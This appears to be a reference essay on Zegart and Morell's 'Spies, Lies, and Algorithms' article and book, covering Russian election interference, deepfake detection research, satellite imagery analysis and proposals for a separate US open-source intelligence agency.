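# "Spies, Lies, and Algorithms": Zegart and Morell on AI, open data and US intelligence

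## The 2019 warning and the agencies it addressed

*Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* is an article by the political scientist Amy Zegart and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, published in the May/June 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Subtitled *Why U.S. Intelligence Agencies Must Adapt or Fail*, it argued that artificial intelligence (AI) and the spread of open data were eroding advantages that US agencies had long held, and that the agencies were reacting too slowly.

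The intelligence community is the group of US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. Zegart and Morell counted 17 of them, including the CIA and the National Security Agency; there are now 18, according to Law & Liberty's review of Zegart's later book. The agencies use spies and technical systems to collect what foreign governments try to hide. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. All-source analysis combines secret and open material.

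Organised American work on open sources began with radio. In February 1941 the Federal Communications Commission obtained funds for a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service, whose staff transcribed and translated foreign broadcasts. On 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its analysts reported that Tokyo radio had grown more hostile and had stopped appealing for peace, as Mercado recounts in *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*. The War Department took over the service in 1946, and it later became the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service. In November 2005 it became the Open Source Center of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the agencies, but it stayed at the CIA, according to ODNI and CIA's *Establishment of the DNI Open Source Center* (2005). In October 2015, in the last change before the article, the CIA renamed the unit the Open Source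 Enterprise and put it inside a new digital directorate, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* records.

Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, had worked on President Clinton's National Security Council staff and written *Spying Blind* (2007), a study of the intelligence failures before 9/11, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Morell had been the CIA's deputy director and then its acting director, and by 2019 he led a consultancy's geopolitical risk practice.

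### The 2016 election

Zegart and Morell begin by praising the agencies, which reorganised after the attacks of September 2001 to prevent another. They rank the years that followed among the most successful in the history of American intelligence, but criticise the agencies for being slow to recognise change. To show how long the agencies took to register the rise of cyber threats, they look for the word "cyber" in the annual threat assessment. It was absent in 2007, and in 2009 it appeared on page 38 of 45, just after a passage on West African drug trafficking. Three years later the defence secretary was warning of a cyberattack on the scale of Pearl Harbor.

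Zegart and Morell write that the first failure of the new era had already happened, during the 2016 presidential election. Russia ran several operations at once, and US agencies caught most of them early. By their account, the agencies noticed almost immediately that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign, passed stolen material to WikiLeaks, and tried to get into state and local voting systems. Officials warned President Obama well before the vote. But the agencies missed a social media campaign in which Russians posed as Americans. It may have begun as early as 2012 and was "well under way by 2014". The agencies knew that Russia used such methods on its own citizens and on Ukraine, but took at least two years to realise it was also using them in the United States.

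The evidence for this is uneven. On 7 October 2016 James Clapper, then DNI, and Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, took the unusual step of publicly accusing Russia, and Zegart and Morell point out that the accusation did not mention social media. The statement from the two men's offices confirms this (DHS and ODNI, 2016). The offices were confident that the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from American political organisations, and they found the leaks consistent with Russian methods. They said that most of the probing of voting systems came from servers operated by a Russian company, but they were not ready to attribute it to the Russian government. They did not mention fake American accounts. Still, officials often withhold what they know, so an omission from a public statement is weak evidence of ignorance.

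The later admissions are stronger evidence that the agencies were slow to recognize the social media operation. Johnson said it was something "that we were just beginning to see". Clapper admitted in his memoir that, as late as mid-2015, the idea of Russian operatives posing as Americans online "would never have occurred to us". In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that its own investigation had exposed a far more extensive effort than the agencies had found even in 2017.

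Zegart and Morell partly excuse the agencies because they had good reason not to point their collection systems at social media inside the United States. But Russians working in Russia ran this campaign, helped by several operatives whom Moscow had sent to the United States in 2014 to study how to make it more effective. The agencies were also already familiar with social media. In the MySpace era, the Open Source Center's director, Doug Naquin, gave a speech, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, describing how his staff watched YouTube, blogs and pictures that people posted from their phones. The gap seems to have been in what the staff were looking for. They read social media to learn about foreigners, and it apparently did not occur to them that foreigners might be posing as Americans.

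None of this shows that the campaign changed the result, and Zegart and Morell write that whether the Kremlin tipped the balance "will never be known". They argue that late detection left the president less time to understand Moscow's intentions and prepare a response. Their statement that the attack reached more than 120 million US citizens could suggest a stronger effect, but Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state content over two years, not that they read it.

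The most direct evidence on effect comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which followed 1,496 Americans. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these respondents followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign influence operations. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, an average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many Russian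 posts as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views and voting preference before the campaign with their views and vote at the end of it. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study is observational, covers only Twitter, and could establish which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people looked at. Its findings have no bearing on the hacked emails. The researchers suggest that the influence campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

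The finding suggests that the agencies failed to prevent less harm than it had seemed, at least on one platform, but it does not answer the charge that they were late. It also suggests a stricter standard than the article's, because an agency that announces a foreign campaign and its gross reach, without measuring who saw it and how often, may add to the alarm the campaign was meant to cause.

### Open data as a help and a threat

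The 2016 case is part of Zegart and Morell's wider argument that almost any technical advance helps both the agencies and their adversaries. Commercial encryption protects American officials, but also terrorists planning an attack. Facial recognition helps find wanted people, but makes it harder for American officers to work under cover. Open data is the example they develop most fully. By 2019, more than half the world's population was online, and anyone with a phone had become an intelligence collector, knowingly or not.

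The cases where this helped come from Ukraine. When Russia invaded the east of the country in 2014, Zegart and Morell judge, the most convincing evidence came from Russian soldiers, who had posted time-stamped photographs with tank transporters and Ukrainian highway signs in the background. Social media also showed a Russian SA-11, an advanced air-defence missile system, on its way into eastern Ukraine just before a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and again on its way back to Russia. Secret sources might have yielded the same facts, but a government can show photographs of this kind to the public and to allies without revealing how it collects intelligence.

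The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden illustrates the danger. Pakistan's armed forces did not detect the US Navy SEALs who landed at his compound in Abbottabad. But Sohaib Athar, an information technology consultant who lived in the town, posted on Twitter that a helicopter was hovering overhead at one in the morning, and later that a blast had shaken his windows. He did not know what he was describing. The article gives no sign that the posts hurt the operation, but Zegart and Morell use them to suggest how a future one might fail. For that to happen, an adversary would have to find the right posts among millions and understand them within minutes, which was hard in 2011 but is the sort of task that AI makes easier.

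Satellites are a more straightforward case of an eroding advantage. Until about a decade before the article, the United States and Russia dominated space with a few bus-sized spy satellites, each costing billions of dollars to design and launch. Then launch prices fell, commercial optics improved and the hardware shrank. According to the article, the number of countries that own and operate satellites had doubled in five years, and annual launches had risen by 400%. In December 2018 a single SpaceX rocket carried 64 small satellites from 17 countries. Zegart and Morell describe these as cheap, about the size of a shoebox, and able to supply images and analysis to paying customers anywhere. They still could not match the US government's own satellites, but a country no longer needed a space programme to get satellite images of its neighbours. In *The Moment of Reckoning*, a later Hoover Institution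 policy brief, Zegart blamed the lack of a coordinated national strategy for letting others "level the intelligence playing field at the expense of the United States".

Little of this depends on AI, despite the article's title. Most of it comes from phones, social platforms and cheap rockets. AI matters more for making sense of the material. Zegart and Morell cite an estimate that the world's stored data doubles every two years, so analysts have more and more to search through to find what matters. Much of it is also unreliable, since bloggers and citizen journalists post for many reasons and tend to prize speed over accuracy. A president or minister can read raw posts on a phone before any analyst has checked them, which tempts leaders into snap judgments and pushes analysts to hurry, at the expense of longer and more careful work.

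### Deepfakes and the trouble with detecting them

Zegart and Morell warned that deepfakes would make it even harder to tell true material from false. Deepfakes are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to pass as real. University researchers had already produced videos in which Barack Obama appeared to say things he never said. Some of the software was simple enough for a high-school student with no background in computing to use. Zegart and Morell asked readers to imagine a realistic video in which a foreign leader plans a secret nuclear weapons programme, or one that incriminates a presidential candidate days before an election.

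Zegart and Morell doubted that detectors would be much use because of a 2014 technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a program that makes fakes against one that detects them. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains it with pictures of the White House. One program, the generator, starts by producing what is essentially random noise. A second program, the discriminator, compares the result with real photographs and easily marks it as fake. The generator adjusts in response, and the cycle repeats. The fakes improve and the discriminator gets worse at telling them from real photographs, until neither program makes further progress. Byman and colleagues add that when somebody releases a new detector, forgers can install it as the discriminator and retrain the generator until its output gets through.

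Many specialists shared this view at the time. In NYU's *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos*, from the run-up to the 2020 election, AI researchers said they were outgunned. The computer scientist Nasir Memon gave a commercial reason: "There's no money to be made out of detecting these things."

The forecast has held up well. A common measure of detectors is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), researchers gathered fakes that had circulated in 2024 and ran open-source detectors on them. The average AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets where the detectors had seemed excellent. Commercial products did better. The best reached 82% accuracy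 on the images, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90%.

Generators have since gone from swapping faces to creating whole scenes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video models to make 2,420 short, silent clips of a single person speaking in public, the format of most political statements. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two slightly older collections. They also mistook about a quarter of the genuine clips for fakes. The best of nine detectors had an AUC of 0.70, and one that had scored 0.94 on an earlier benchmark fell to 0.50. Developers had trained all nine on a face-manipulation dataset from 2019, so outdated training data explains part of the drop.

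Fake war and disaster footage, which intelligence analysts have more reason to care about, is no easier to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took the first frames of real crisis videos and used nine generators to create continuations. All five human reviewers judged 633 of the resulting clips to be real, and on those clips seven conventional detectors averaged an AUC of 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Five configurations of detectors built on language models caught 46.0% of the fakes before the researchers simulated the effects of online sharing on the videos, and 1.4% afterward.

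In November 2026, Liu, Luan and colleagues isolated the reason in *Reality Perception Gap*. Social platforms compress a video each time somebody uploads it, and compression wipes out the faint pixel-level traces that many detectors depend on. WaveRep, one of the strongest detectors, had an AUC of 0.93 on the original files but was close to guessing after five rounds of compression. Another, D3, was unaffected by reposting, but its AUC never rose much above 0.69. Several detectors built on vision-language models, which judge a clip partly by whether its content is plausible, missed more fakes when the clip showed war, crime or disaster, because real footage of such events is also chaotic and of poor quality. People did no better than the detectors, and on a sample of 22 clips, 13 AI specialists were no more accurate than 212 undergraduates.

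Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors, and none caught more than 15% of the fakes when allowed to flag only 1% of genuine videos. If an analyst received 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, WaveRep, the best detector on this measure, would flag roughly 14 of the fakes and 99 genuine videos, and would miss the other 86 fakes.

Zegart and Morell were right about the outcome, but the mechanism they described explains only part of it. Most current video generators are not GANs but diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Nobody in the 2026 tests trained a generator to beat a particular detector. The detectors failed against ordinary compression and ordinary commercial and open-source models. A hostile intelligence service that trained against a known detector would presumably do even better.

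Forgers are using the technology. In March 2022 a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In July 2025 foreign ministers, a member of Congress and a governor received messages in an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice, and some of the recipients answered, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*. Its author writes that a convincing clone can require as little as 15 seconds of audio. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) also reports investment scams that impersonated the governor of the Bank of Italy, and AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm campaign. The forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, CBS News reported in *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* in October 2026, though his figure is a guess and not a count.

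Platforms and researchers have started looking for other defences. In November 2026 TikTok extended a detection tool for public figures worldwide ahead of European elections, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, reports that structured training makes people much better at spotting fake faces, an easier task than judging a compressed war video. Liu and colleagues favour building a signature into the generator, so that removing it ruins the picture. That would help with companies that cooperate, but a foreign service running its own model has no reason to sign its forgeries.

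Intelligence analysts can also do things that none of these tests allowed, such as asking who posted a clip first, comparing it with satellite images of the same place, or checking it against intercepted communications. Zelenskyy's office didn't need a detector to disown the 2022 video immediately. It had warned before the war that something like it was coming.

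## The proposed reforms and the 2022 book

Checking a suspect video against satellite images or intercepts takes technical staff, searchable data and some help from the companies that run the platforms. Zegart and Morell thought the agencies were short of all three, but acknowledged that they had made a start. The CIA's digital directorate had brought technical specialists and open-source officers closer to its spies and analysts, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had begun using AI on satellite images, and several agencies were moving their data to cloud systems that analysts could search faster. But these were separate efforts, and Zegart and Morell wanted a strategy for the whole intelligence community.

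### A strategy built on American strengths

Zegart and Morell found the government's 2019 National Intelligence Strategy complacent in tone and vague in content. The strategy urged the agencies to coordinate better and make more of their partnerships, and devoted half a page to innovation.

The article's alternative starts from American strengths that rivals cannot easily copy. The United States has many allies, including its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). It has a diverse population, which helps with spying abroad. Its open society lets ideas circulate and helps persuade foreigners to take its side, and no rival can match its record of producing new technology. Zegart and Morell were arguing against people in the foreign policy debate who, as they saw it, dwelt on American weakness and half envied efficient dictatorships.

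Openness is the most doubtful item on the list. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center a month before her book came out, Zegart called it "the worst of all worlds" that adversaries could freely collect Americans' data online while Americans could see little of what went on inside China. A strategy that counts openness as a strength also has to specify which data to protect, and the article does not do this.

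Zegart and Morell left most of the detail to a blue-ribbon commission that Congress would create and oversee. That choice looks awkward given Zegart's later book, in which she calls Congress the least reformed part of the intelligence system. According to Law & Liberty's summary, she argues that members of the intelligence committees win few votes for their work, do not control the agencies' budgets, and face term limits that keep them from becoming experts.

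The article names some areas where change was plainly needed. Its best-known proposal is a separate agency for open sources. It also calls for changes to hiring practices, which dated from a time when intelligence officers spent their whole careers in government. By 2019 some agencies were losing many of their best recruits after a few years, and slow, bureaucratic recruitment kept others from joining. Zegart and Morell wanted fewer lifelong officials and more "ambassadors", young and mid-career technologists who would move between government and industry and build trust on both sides.

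Zegart later narrowed the idea. She told the Combating Terrorism Center that the government could train its own programmers, and that its senior leaders mainly needed to learn what technology can do for them. Only people at the forefront of a field had to move in and out of government. To reach them early, she suggested that the government offer computer science departments its own hard problems and the means to work on them, because doctoral students tend to choose research topics that suit the tools in their laboratories, and industry supplies those tools.

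Relations with technology companies were worse. The companies still distrusted the government because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had exposed its surveillance programmes in 2013. Twitter would not do business with the intelligence agencies. A former technology executive told one of the two authors that the industry saw American intelligence much as it saw Chinese government agents, as an adversary to keep out of its systems. The agencies had grievances too. Google had refused to work with the Pentagon on AI that could go into weapons, yet it was considering a censored search engine for China. A Russian deep-learning project, iPavlov, used hardware from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and an Nvidia vice president had said publicly that the company sold to everyone.

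The war in Ukraine changed some of this. When Russia invaded in 2022, Microsoft's threat centre detected new malware aimed at Ukrainian ministries, and within hours the company was working with Ukrainian, American and NATO officials, according to Law & Liberty. Technology executives with new security clearances were joining briefings from the National Security Agency. This is good evidence that companies will help against an invader who is attacking their customers' computers, but weaker evidence of how they would act if helping meant giving up a large market.

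Zegart and Morell put objectivity above all these reforms. They argue that policymakers trust intelligence, even though it is sometimes wrong, because they believe nobody has shaped it to suit a party or a policy. President Trump had publicly disparaged his intelligence officials and rejected their assessments, which put pressure on them to please him. Zegart and Morell judged that the agencies were holding firm under Dan Coats, then DNI, but at considerable risk. They offer no mechanism for protecting objectivity, and it is hard to see what a commission or a new hiring system could do about pressure from a president.

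### Counting trucks

In the article, Zegart and Morell say little about what AI would do inside an agency. Zegart went further in her March 2021 Hoover Institution brief, describing AI as a way to augment analysts rather than replace them. Programs would find objects in satellite images, sift open data, and map who knows whom to help case officers spot people worth recruiting. Analysts would spend the time they saved on harder work, such as considering alternative explanations.

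Her main example is a 2021 Stanford study in which a machine-learning program counted trucks crossing from China to North Korea on hundreds of satellite images. The program was as accurate as an experienced imagery analyst and 225 times faster.

Zegart describes the study in one sentence and does not name its authors. She does not say how many trucks they counted, how sharp the images were, whether the ratio allows for the time people spent preparing the program, or what the researchers checked the counts against. The last omission matters most because, if they checked against an analyst's count, equal accuracy would mean only that the program agreed with people, and both could have missed the same trucks.

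Judging by other figures, the speed is plausible, but the ratio depends heavily on the task. University of Missouri researchers used a neural network to help analysts search about 90,000 square kilometres of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. SpaceNews reported that the average search took 42 minutes and was more than 80 times as efficient as the traditional method, which implies that unaided analysts would have needed at least 56 hours. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) estimated, in a project on thermal satellite images, that an analyst can review only about 100 square kilometres of imagery a day. At that rate the same area would take 900 days. Looking for one kind of large installation is much quicker than examining everything in an image, so a program can seem dozens or thousands of times faster than a person, depending on the person's task.

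A count of trucks in a picture is also not a measure of trade. Kaack, Chen and Morgan (2019), in *Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images*, trained a network to count trucks and used the counts to predict a road's average daily truck traffic over a year. They noted that an image captures a single moment, whereas conventional traffic estimates cover a much longer period. Even a perfect count will mislead if the satellite passed over on a quiet day.

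This difficulty had already come up at the North Korean border, where analysts were trying to tell whether China was restricting North Korea's trade. The arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) argued that many coarser images would answer this question better than a few very sharp ones. Nobody could reliably count vehicles in images with a resolution of two to four metres, so the Stanford program would have had little to count. But it was easy to see whether the customs areas were busy, and the images did not fit the idea that China was inflicting much economic pain.

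By 2024, the automatic detection of simple objects, such as ships, was ordinary. Stanford HAI said it had long helped imagery analysts.

The border example better supports Zegart's view of how to divide work between analysts and algorithms, since somebody had to realise that the question called for more pictures rather than sharper ones. She said in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms are good at counting trucks on a bridge but cannot work out what the trucks mean. She made the same point to the Combating Terrorism Center about missile sites, which a program can find so that an analyst can work out what Kim Jong Un intends. But she made this distinction before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and researchers have since tested how much of the judging machines can do.

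Zegart favoured one idea that already blurred this distinction. She served on a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The task force proposed AI "red cells", teams that would use only open sources and AI to challenge the conclusions of analysts working from secrets. If an analyst had a view of what the Russians were doing, the red cell might come up with a different one, and AI would then be helping to dispute what the evidence meant.

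### From textbook to warning

Zegart's book, *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms: The History and Future of American Intelligence*, came out in February 2022. She had planned it about ten years earlier as an undergraduate textbook, after polling her students at UCLA and finding that most of what they knew about intelligence came from spy films and television. Snowden's disclosures, the rise of cyber threats and new technologies followed. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she says she set out to write "Intelligence 101" and ended up with "Intelligence 2.0". The book still has textbook-style chapters on the history of American intelligence, analysis, counterintelligence, covert action and congressional oversight.

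The newer argument rests on what Zegart calls the five "mores": more threats, speed, data, customers and competitors. Threats have multiplied because oceans and military power give little protection online, and even a strong country is exposed if it runs on networks. One of the book's cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Reality of Spying* (2022), is the Chinese theft of more than 21 million security clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management. On speed, Zegart told Stanford HAI that President Kennedy had 13 days to deliberate over Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Bush had 13 hours on 9/11 to weigh who was responsible, and a president today might have 13 minutes, though she ties the last figure to no actual crisis. On data, her Hoover Institution brief gives an estimate of nearly 300 billion emails sent and 350 million photographs posted to Facebook on an average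 day in 2019.

The customers for intelligence have changed too. In 2011, White House calendars listed the planning meetings for the bin Laden raid as "Mickey Mouse" meetings, and not even the director of the FBI knew about them. Now voters need to know about foreign interference in elections, and the companies that run power grids need to know who is trying to break into them. Intelligence officers are not used to this audience. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Zegart recalls that when a group of CIA officials ran a simulation for her class, their public affairs officer would not tell her his last name.

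Her example of competition is a fire in Iran. On 2 July 2020 a weather satellite picked up a blaze at what looked like a construction shed, and the image reached Twitter. Within hours two private analysts, one in Washington and one in California, had concluded it was an explosion at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. By that night reporters were asking the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whether Israel had sabotaged the plant.

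Zegart spent two years on the chapter about such people. They range from experts such as Frank Pabian, a former weapons inspector, to amateurs such as Jacob Bogle, a coin dealer in Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Working from home, Bogle has made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea, according to an article carried by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Private trackers have identified parts of the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and found hundreds of new Chinese missile silos. But they have no compulsory training or quality control, nobody loses a job over a mistake, and errors can spread widely before anyone corrects them.

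Zegart also sees a danger when private analysts are right. If they check the facts of a crisis in public and in real time, leaders may find it harder to negotiate in secret or back down without losing face. During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the United States secretly supported the rebels. The Soviets knew, and the Americans knew that they knew, but both governments pretended otherwise. Zegart told the Combating Terrorism Center that this "useful fiction" helped keep the Cold War from escalating.

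This worry is reasonable, but so far it rests on one old case. The Afghan pretence depended on two governments declining to confirm what both knew, and a government can still decline to do so after a satellite picture appears online. Natanz shows how quickly a government can come under pressure to respond, but Zegart does not claim that this pressure made the dispute with Iran harder to contain.

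### Spy fiction and the people who believe it

The students' answers led Zegart to run two national surveys. Americans who watched or read a lot of spy fiction were far more likely to approve of waterboarding suspected terrorists and of searching Americans' phone records without a warrant. She takes this to mean that fiction shapes opinion, but a survey of this kind cannot distinguish that from the possibility that people who already favour harsh methods enjoy watching heroes use them.

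Her evidence about officials is more direct. In 2002 Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, a military lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, ran brainstorming sessions on interrogation and went on to approve waterboarding, sexual humiliation and the use of dogs. She later said that Jack Bauer, the agent who tortures suspects in the television series *24*, "gave people lots of ideas". In 2009 senators considering Leon Panetta's nomination as CIA director asked what he would do with a prisoner who knew of an imminent attack, a situation that experts say happens in films rather than in real life. After the release of *Zero Dark Thirty*, about the hunt for bin Laden, Morell, then the CIA's acting director, wrote to the agency's own staff that the film "takes significant artistic license, while portraying itself as historically accurate".

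### What reviewers disputed

Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about whom it was for. The Washington Examiner's reviewer found parts of it elementary and thought nobody should need to be told that intelligence is not policymaking, but excused this, saying that members of Congress know next to nothing about the subject. Fitzgerald, in *What Does Intelligence Look Like in the Future?*, wanted less about the past and more about the future, including an answer on whether to create an open-source agency. Zegart had already endorsed creating one in the 2019 article and again in the 2021 brief.

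Zegart's best defence of the elementary chapters is a poll she ran in 2013, a few months after Snowden's leaks put the National Security Agency in the news. She told McKinsey that only half of Americans knew the agency makes and breaks codes, and that at least three-quarters either wrongly believed it did things like interrogate detainees or did not know whether it did. Academics had done little to inform them. She found that only five of the 2,700 articles published in leading political science journals over 15 years touched on American intelligence.

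Zegart told the Combating Terrorism Center that friends in the agencies had often criticised her for studying only failures. She conceded the point but answered, "Your successes are silent, and your failures are public." In the book she tries to correct the imbalance by discussing the search for bin Laden, which succeeded after analysts dropped their assumptions that he was hiding in the mountains, heavily guarded and away from his family.

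Kimber (2024), in *Intelligence in the Digital Age*, judged that the recommendations were still valid two years later and that the government had adopted many similar ones. Kimber, who had spent 37 years at the CIA and had run its spying operations, wanted a chapter on human spying, including how smart cities and connected devices affect it. This is a real gap, because cameras and phone data threaten undercover officers more than they threaten analysts. Kimber also wanted an update on generative AI, which had arrived since publication. Kimber agrees most strongly with the book on closer partnership with industry, but is not neutral on this, having since joined a technology company as its vice president for intelligence community strategy.

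Others doubted that industry would cooperate. Law & Liberty noted that reluctant executives and a doubtful public could not be counted on to take part, and that receiving good intelligence is not the same as acting on it. Cleveland Review of Books' *Renovating U.S. Intelligence* went further, arguing that it is futile to ask technology companies for loyalty to a state because they answer to shareholders and global markets. Microsoft's conduct over Ukraine is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Zegart does not assume that loyalty will be enough. She told McKinsey that the incentives of companies and government "are not perfectly aligned", and she treats partnership as something the two sides still have to work out.

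In the most recent of these reviews, published in *Joint Force Quarterly* in December 2025, Nalonie Tyrrell, who teaches at the National Defense University, raised a problem that the book's first readers did not. She praised Zegart's account of how secrecy worsens analysts' biases by shielding their judgments from outside criticism, then applied the warning to AI. Officers increasingly rely on tools that can be biased or invent facts, and a flawed estimate can have consequences in the field. In 2021 Zegart had hoped that AI red cells would expose human analysts' mistaken assumptions. But if the analysts and the red cell use similar models, they may share the same errors, and agreement between them would prove little. Zegart had seen part of this difficulty, telling the Combating Terrorism Center she worried that officials treated AI as "magic fairy dust" without knowing when it worked or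 what its risks were.

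## The dispute over a separate open-source agency

Zegart proposed, among other things, a new agency to address the problem of officials who trusted AI without knowing when it worked. Its staff would try tools on unclassified data and pass the good ones to the agencies that handle secrets. But Zegart and Morell's main argument, in their 2019 article, was that an organisation built to obtain secrets would always give secrets the money and attention. Leaving open-source work inside the CIA was "akin to keeping the air force within the army", they wrote (quoted in Favere, 2024, *Debating Open Source*). They applied the argument to every existing agency, so moving the work from the CIA to another one would not have satisfied them.

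Zegart later told the Combating Terrorism Center that American air power did not get the attention it needed until the air force became a separate service after the Second World War. She expected a separate open-source agency to give open sources an advocate "pounding the table" for them. Its engineers could experiment quickly because they would work only with unclassified material. The agency could also open offices in cities such as Austin, Denver and Portland, and hire people who would not move to Washington. She wanted it to work with outside investigators, such as the volunteer group Bellingcat, and learn how they check one another's findings.

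Zegart admitted she had been reluctant to recommend a 19th intelligence agency, because each new one makes the rest harder to coordinate, but she decided that open sources would never get the priority they needed without one.

The 9/11 Commission had already recommended an open-source agency about 15 years before Zegart and Morell's article (Scott, 2024, *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency*). A commission on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons also found that intelligence agencies made poor use of public information.

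### Whether money would do instead

Giving the existing open-source units more money would be cheaper than creating a new agency, but Zegart (2023) argues in *I Spy a Problem* that it would not be enough. US intelligence spending rose by 49% after inflation between 2001 and 2022, to $89.8 billion, yet she found the agencies slow to adapt to new technology. They had been just as slow to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s, when their budgets were shrinking. She therefore blames their structures, cultures and career incentives.

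Her main evidence is the case of two 9/11 hijackers. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar held a US visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi had already entered the country. Between 50 and 60 CIA officials had access to this information. For about a year and a half, none of them put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI, because the CIA had never routinely watchlisted suspected terrorists. When the CIA did tell the FBI, 19 days before the attacks, the bureau gave the search for the men, who had been living in San Diego under their own names, to one of its 56 field offices. It gave the search the lowest priority and assigned it to an agent who had just finished his first year.

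A bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped. But the case also seems to count against creating another agency, since the problem was that information didn't pass between two that already existed. The later reforms that Zegart credits with preventing another major attack include a joint counterterrorism centre and closer work between intelligence officers and the military, both of which brought organisations together.

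The budget comparison is also rough because it covers two periods and the published totals do not show what any agency spent on open sources. Zegart concedes that nobody knows how much difference money makes. Her stronger point is that no agency controls a budget, can hire staff and has a say in decisions on behalf of open sources.

### What the CSIS task force recommended

Zegart told the Combating Terrorism Center that she had argued for a dedicated agency while on the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) task force, and that its report included this argument. Favere instead places the task force among those who would strengthen the existing units. Neither description quite fits CSIS's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021). No commissioner thought a single directorate of the CIA was the right home for the community's main open-source unit, but they could not agree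 on a better one.

Zegart and Morell considered three options for housing open-source intelligence. An independent agency could serve the whole intelligence community while staying close to its daily work, but the government would have to build it almost from scratch. The State Department already relied heavily on unclassified information and could deal easily with companies and universities, but a unit there might lose touch with intelligence analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence served every agency, but its job was to coordinate them rather than to run a large centre.

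The task force recommended that the Office of the DNI and Congress commission a study of the options, including a new agency. In the meantime, it wanted the office to put one official in charge of improving the use of open sources. It also wanted the intelligence community to open unclassified offices near technology centres, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area. Those offices would have delivered one of the three gains Zegart expected from a new agency, recruitment outside Washington, without creating one.

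Avril Haines co-chaired the task force but left at the end of July 2020, about six months before its report came out. The recommendations could still look like her plans because she became DNI the month the report was published.

CSIS also listed as a drawback that open sources might never thrive in a community that prefers classified data, even with an agency of their own. This bears directly on Zegart and Morell's central argument. A separate agency would give open-source officers their own budget, but their reports would still go to analysts and officials who trust secrets more.

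### Outsource, integrate or separate

In 2024 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, devoted much of an issue to the question. Amelia Favere, who had spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source unit, reviewed the public debate for the journal and found three camps. One wanted to outsource the work, another wanted to strengthen what the agencies already had, and the third wanted a new agency.

Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer, would outsource open-source intelligence. He told a congressional commission on China in 2022 that the agencies could overcome their limits only by radically changing their missions and budgets, which could dangerously harm their other work. The law also restricts what the agencies may collect about Americans, so they cannot match what companies do with commercial data. Stoff and other former officers proposed a government-funded consortium that would supply research,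 tools and data. It would vet sources, set prices and encourage common standards, according to *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT* in the same journal.

Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Innovation*, developed the idea in more detail for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit focused on American technological competitiveness. They called their version Os-N-Tel and modelled it on In-Q-Tel, the non-profit that invests in technology for the intelligence community. A small staff would find companies with useful data, check them and handle their contracts, which can take the agencies many months. Congress could have the consortium running within a fiscal year. They meant it as an interim step towards a full open-source agency, which would need strong support from the White House and Congress and would take longer to set up.

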